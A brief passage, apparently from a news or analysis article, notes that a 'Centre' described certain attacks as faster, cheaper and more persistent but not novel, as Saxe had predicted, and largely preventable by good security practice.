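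Both sides can find support in the Centre's description of the attacks. The Centre said they were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, which is the kind of harm Saxe had predicted. It also said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them.
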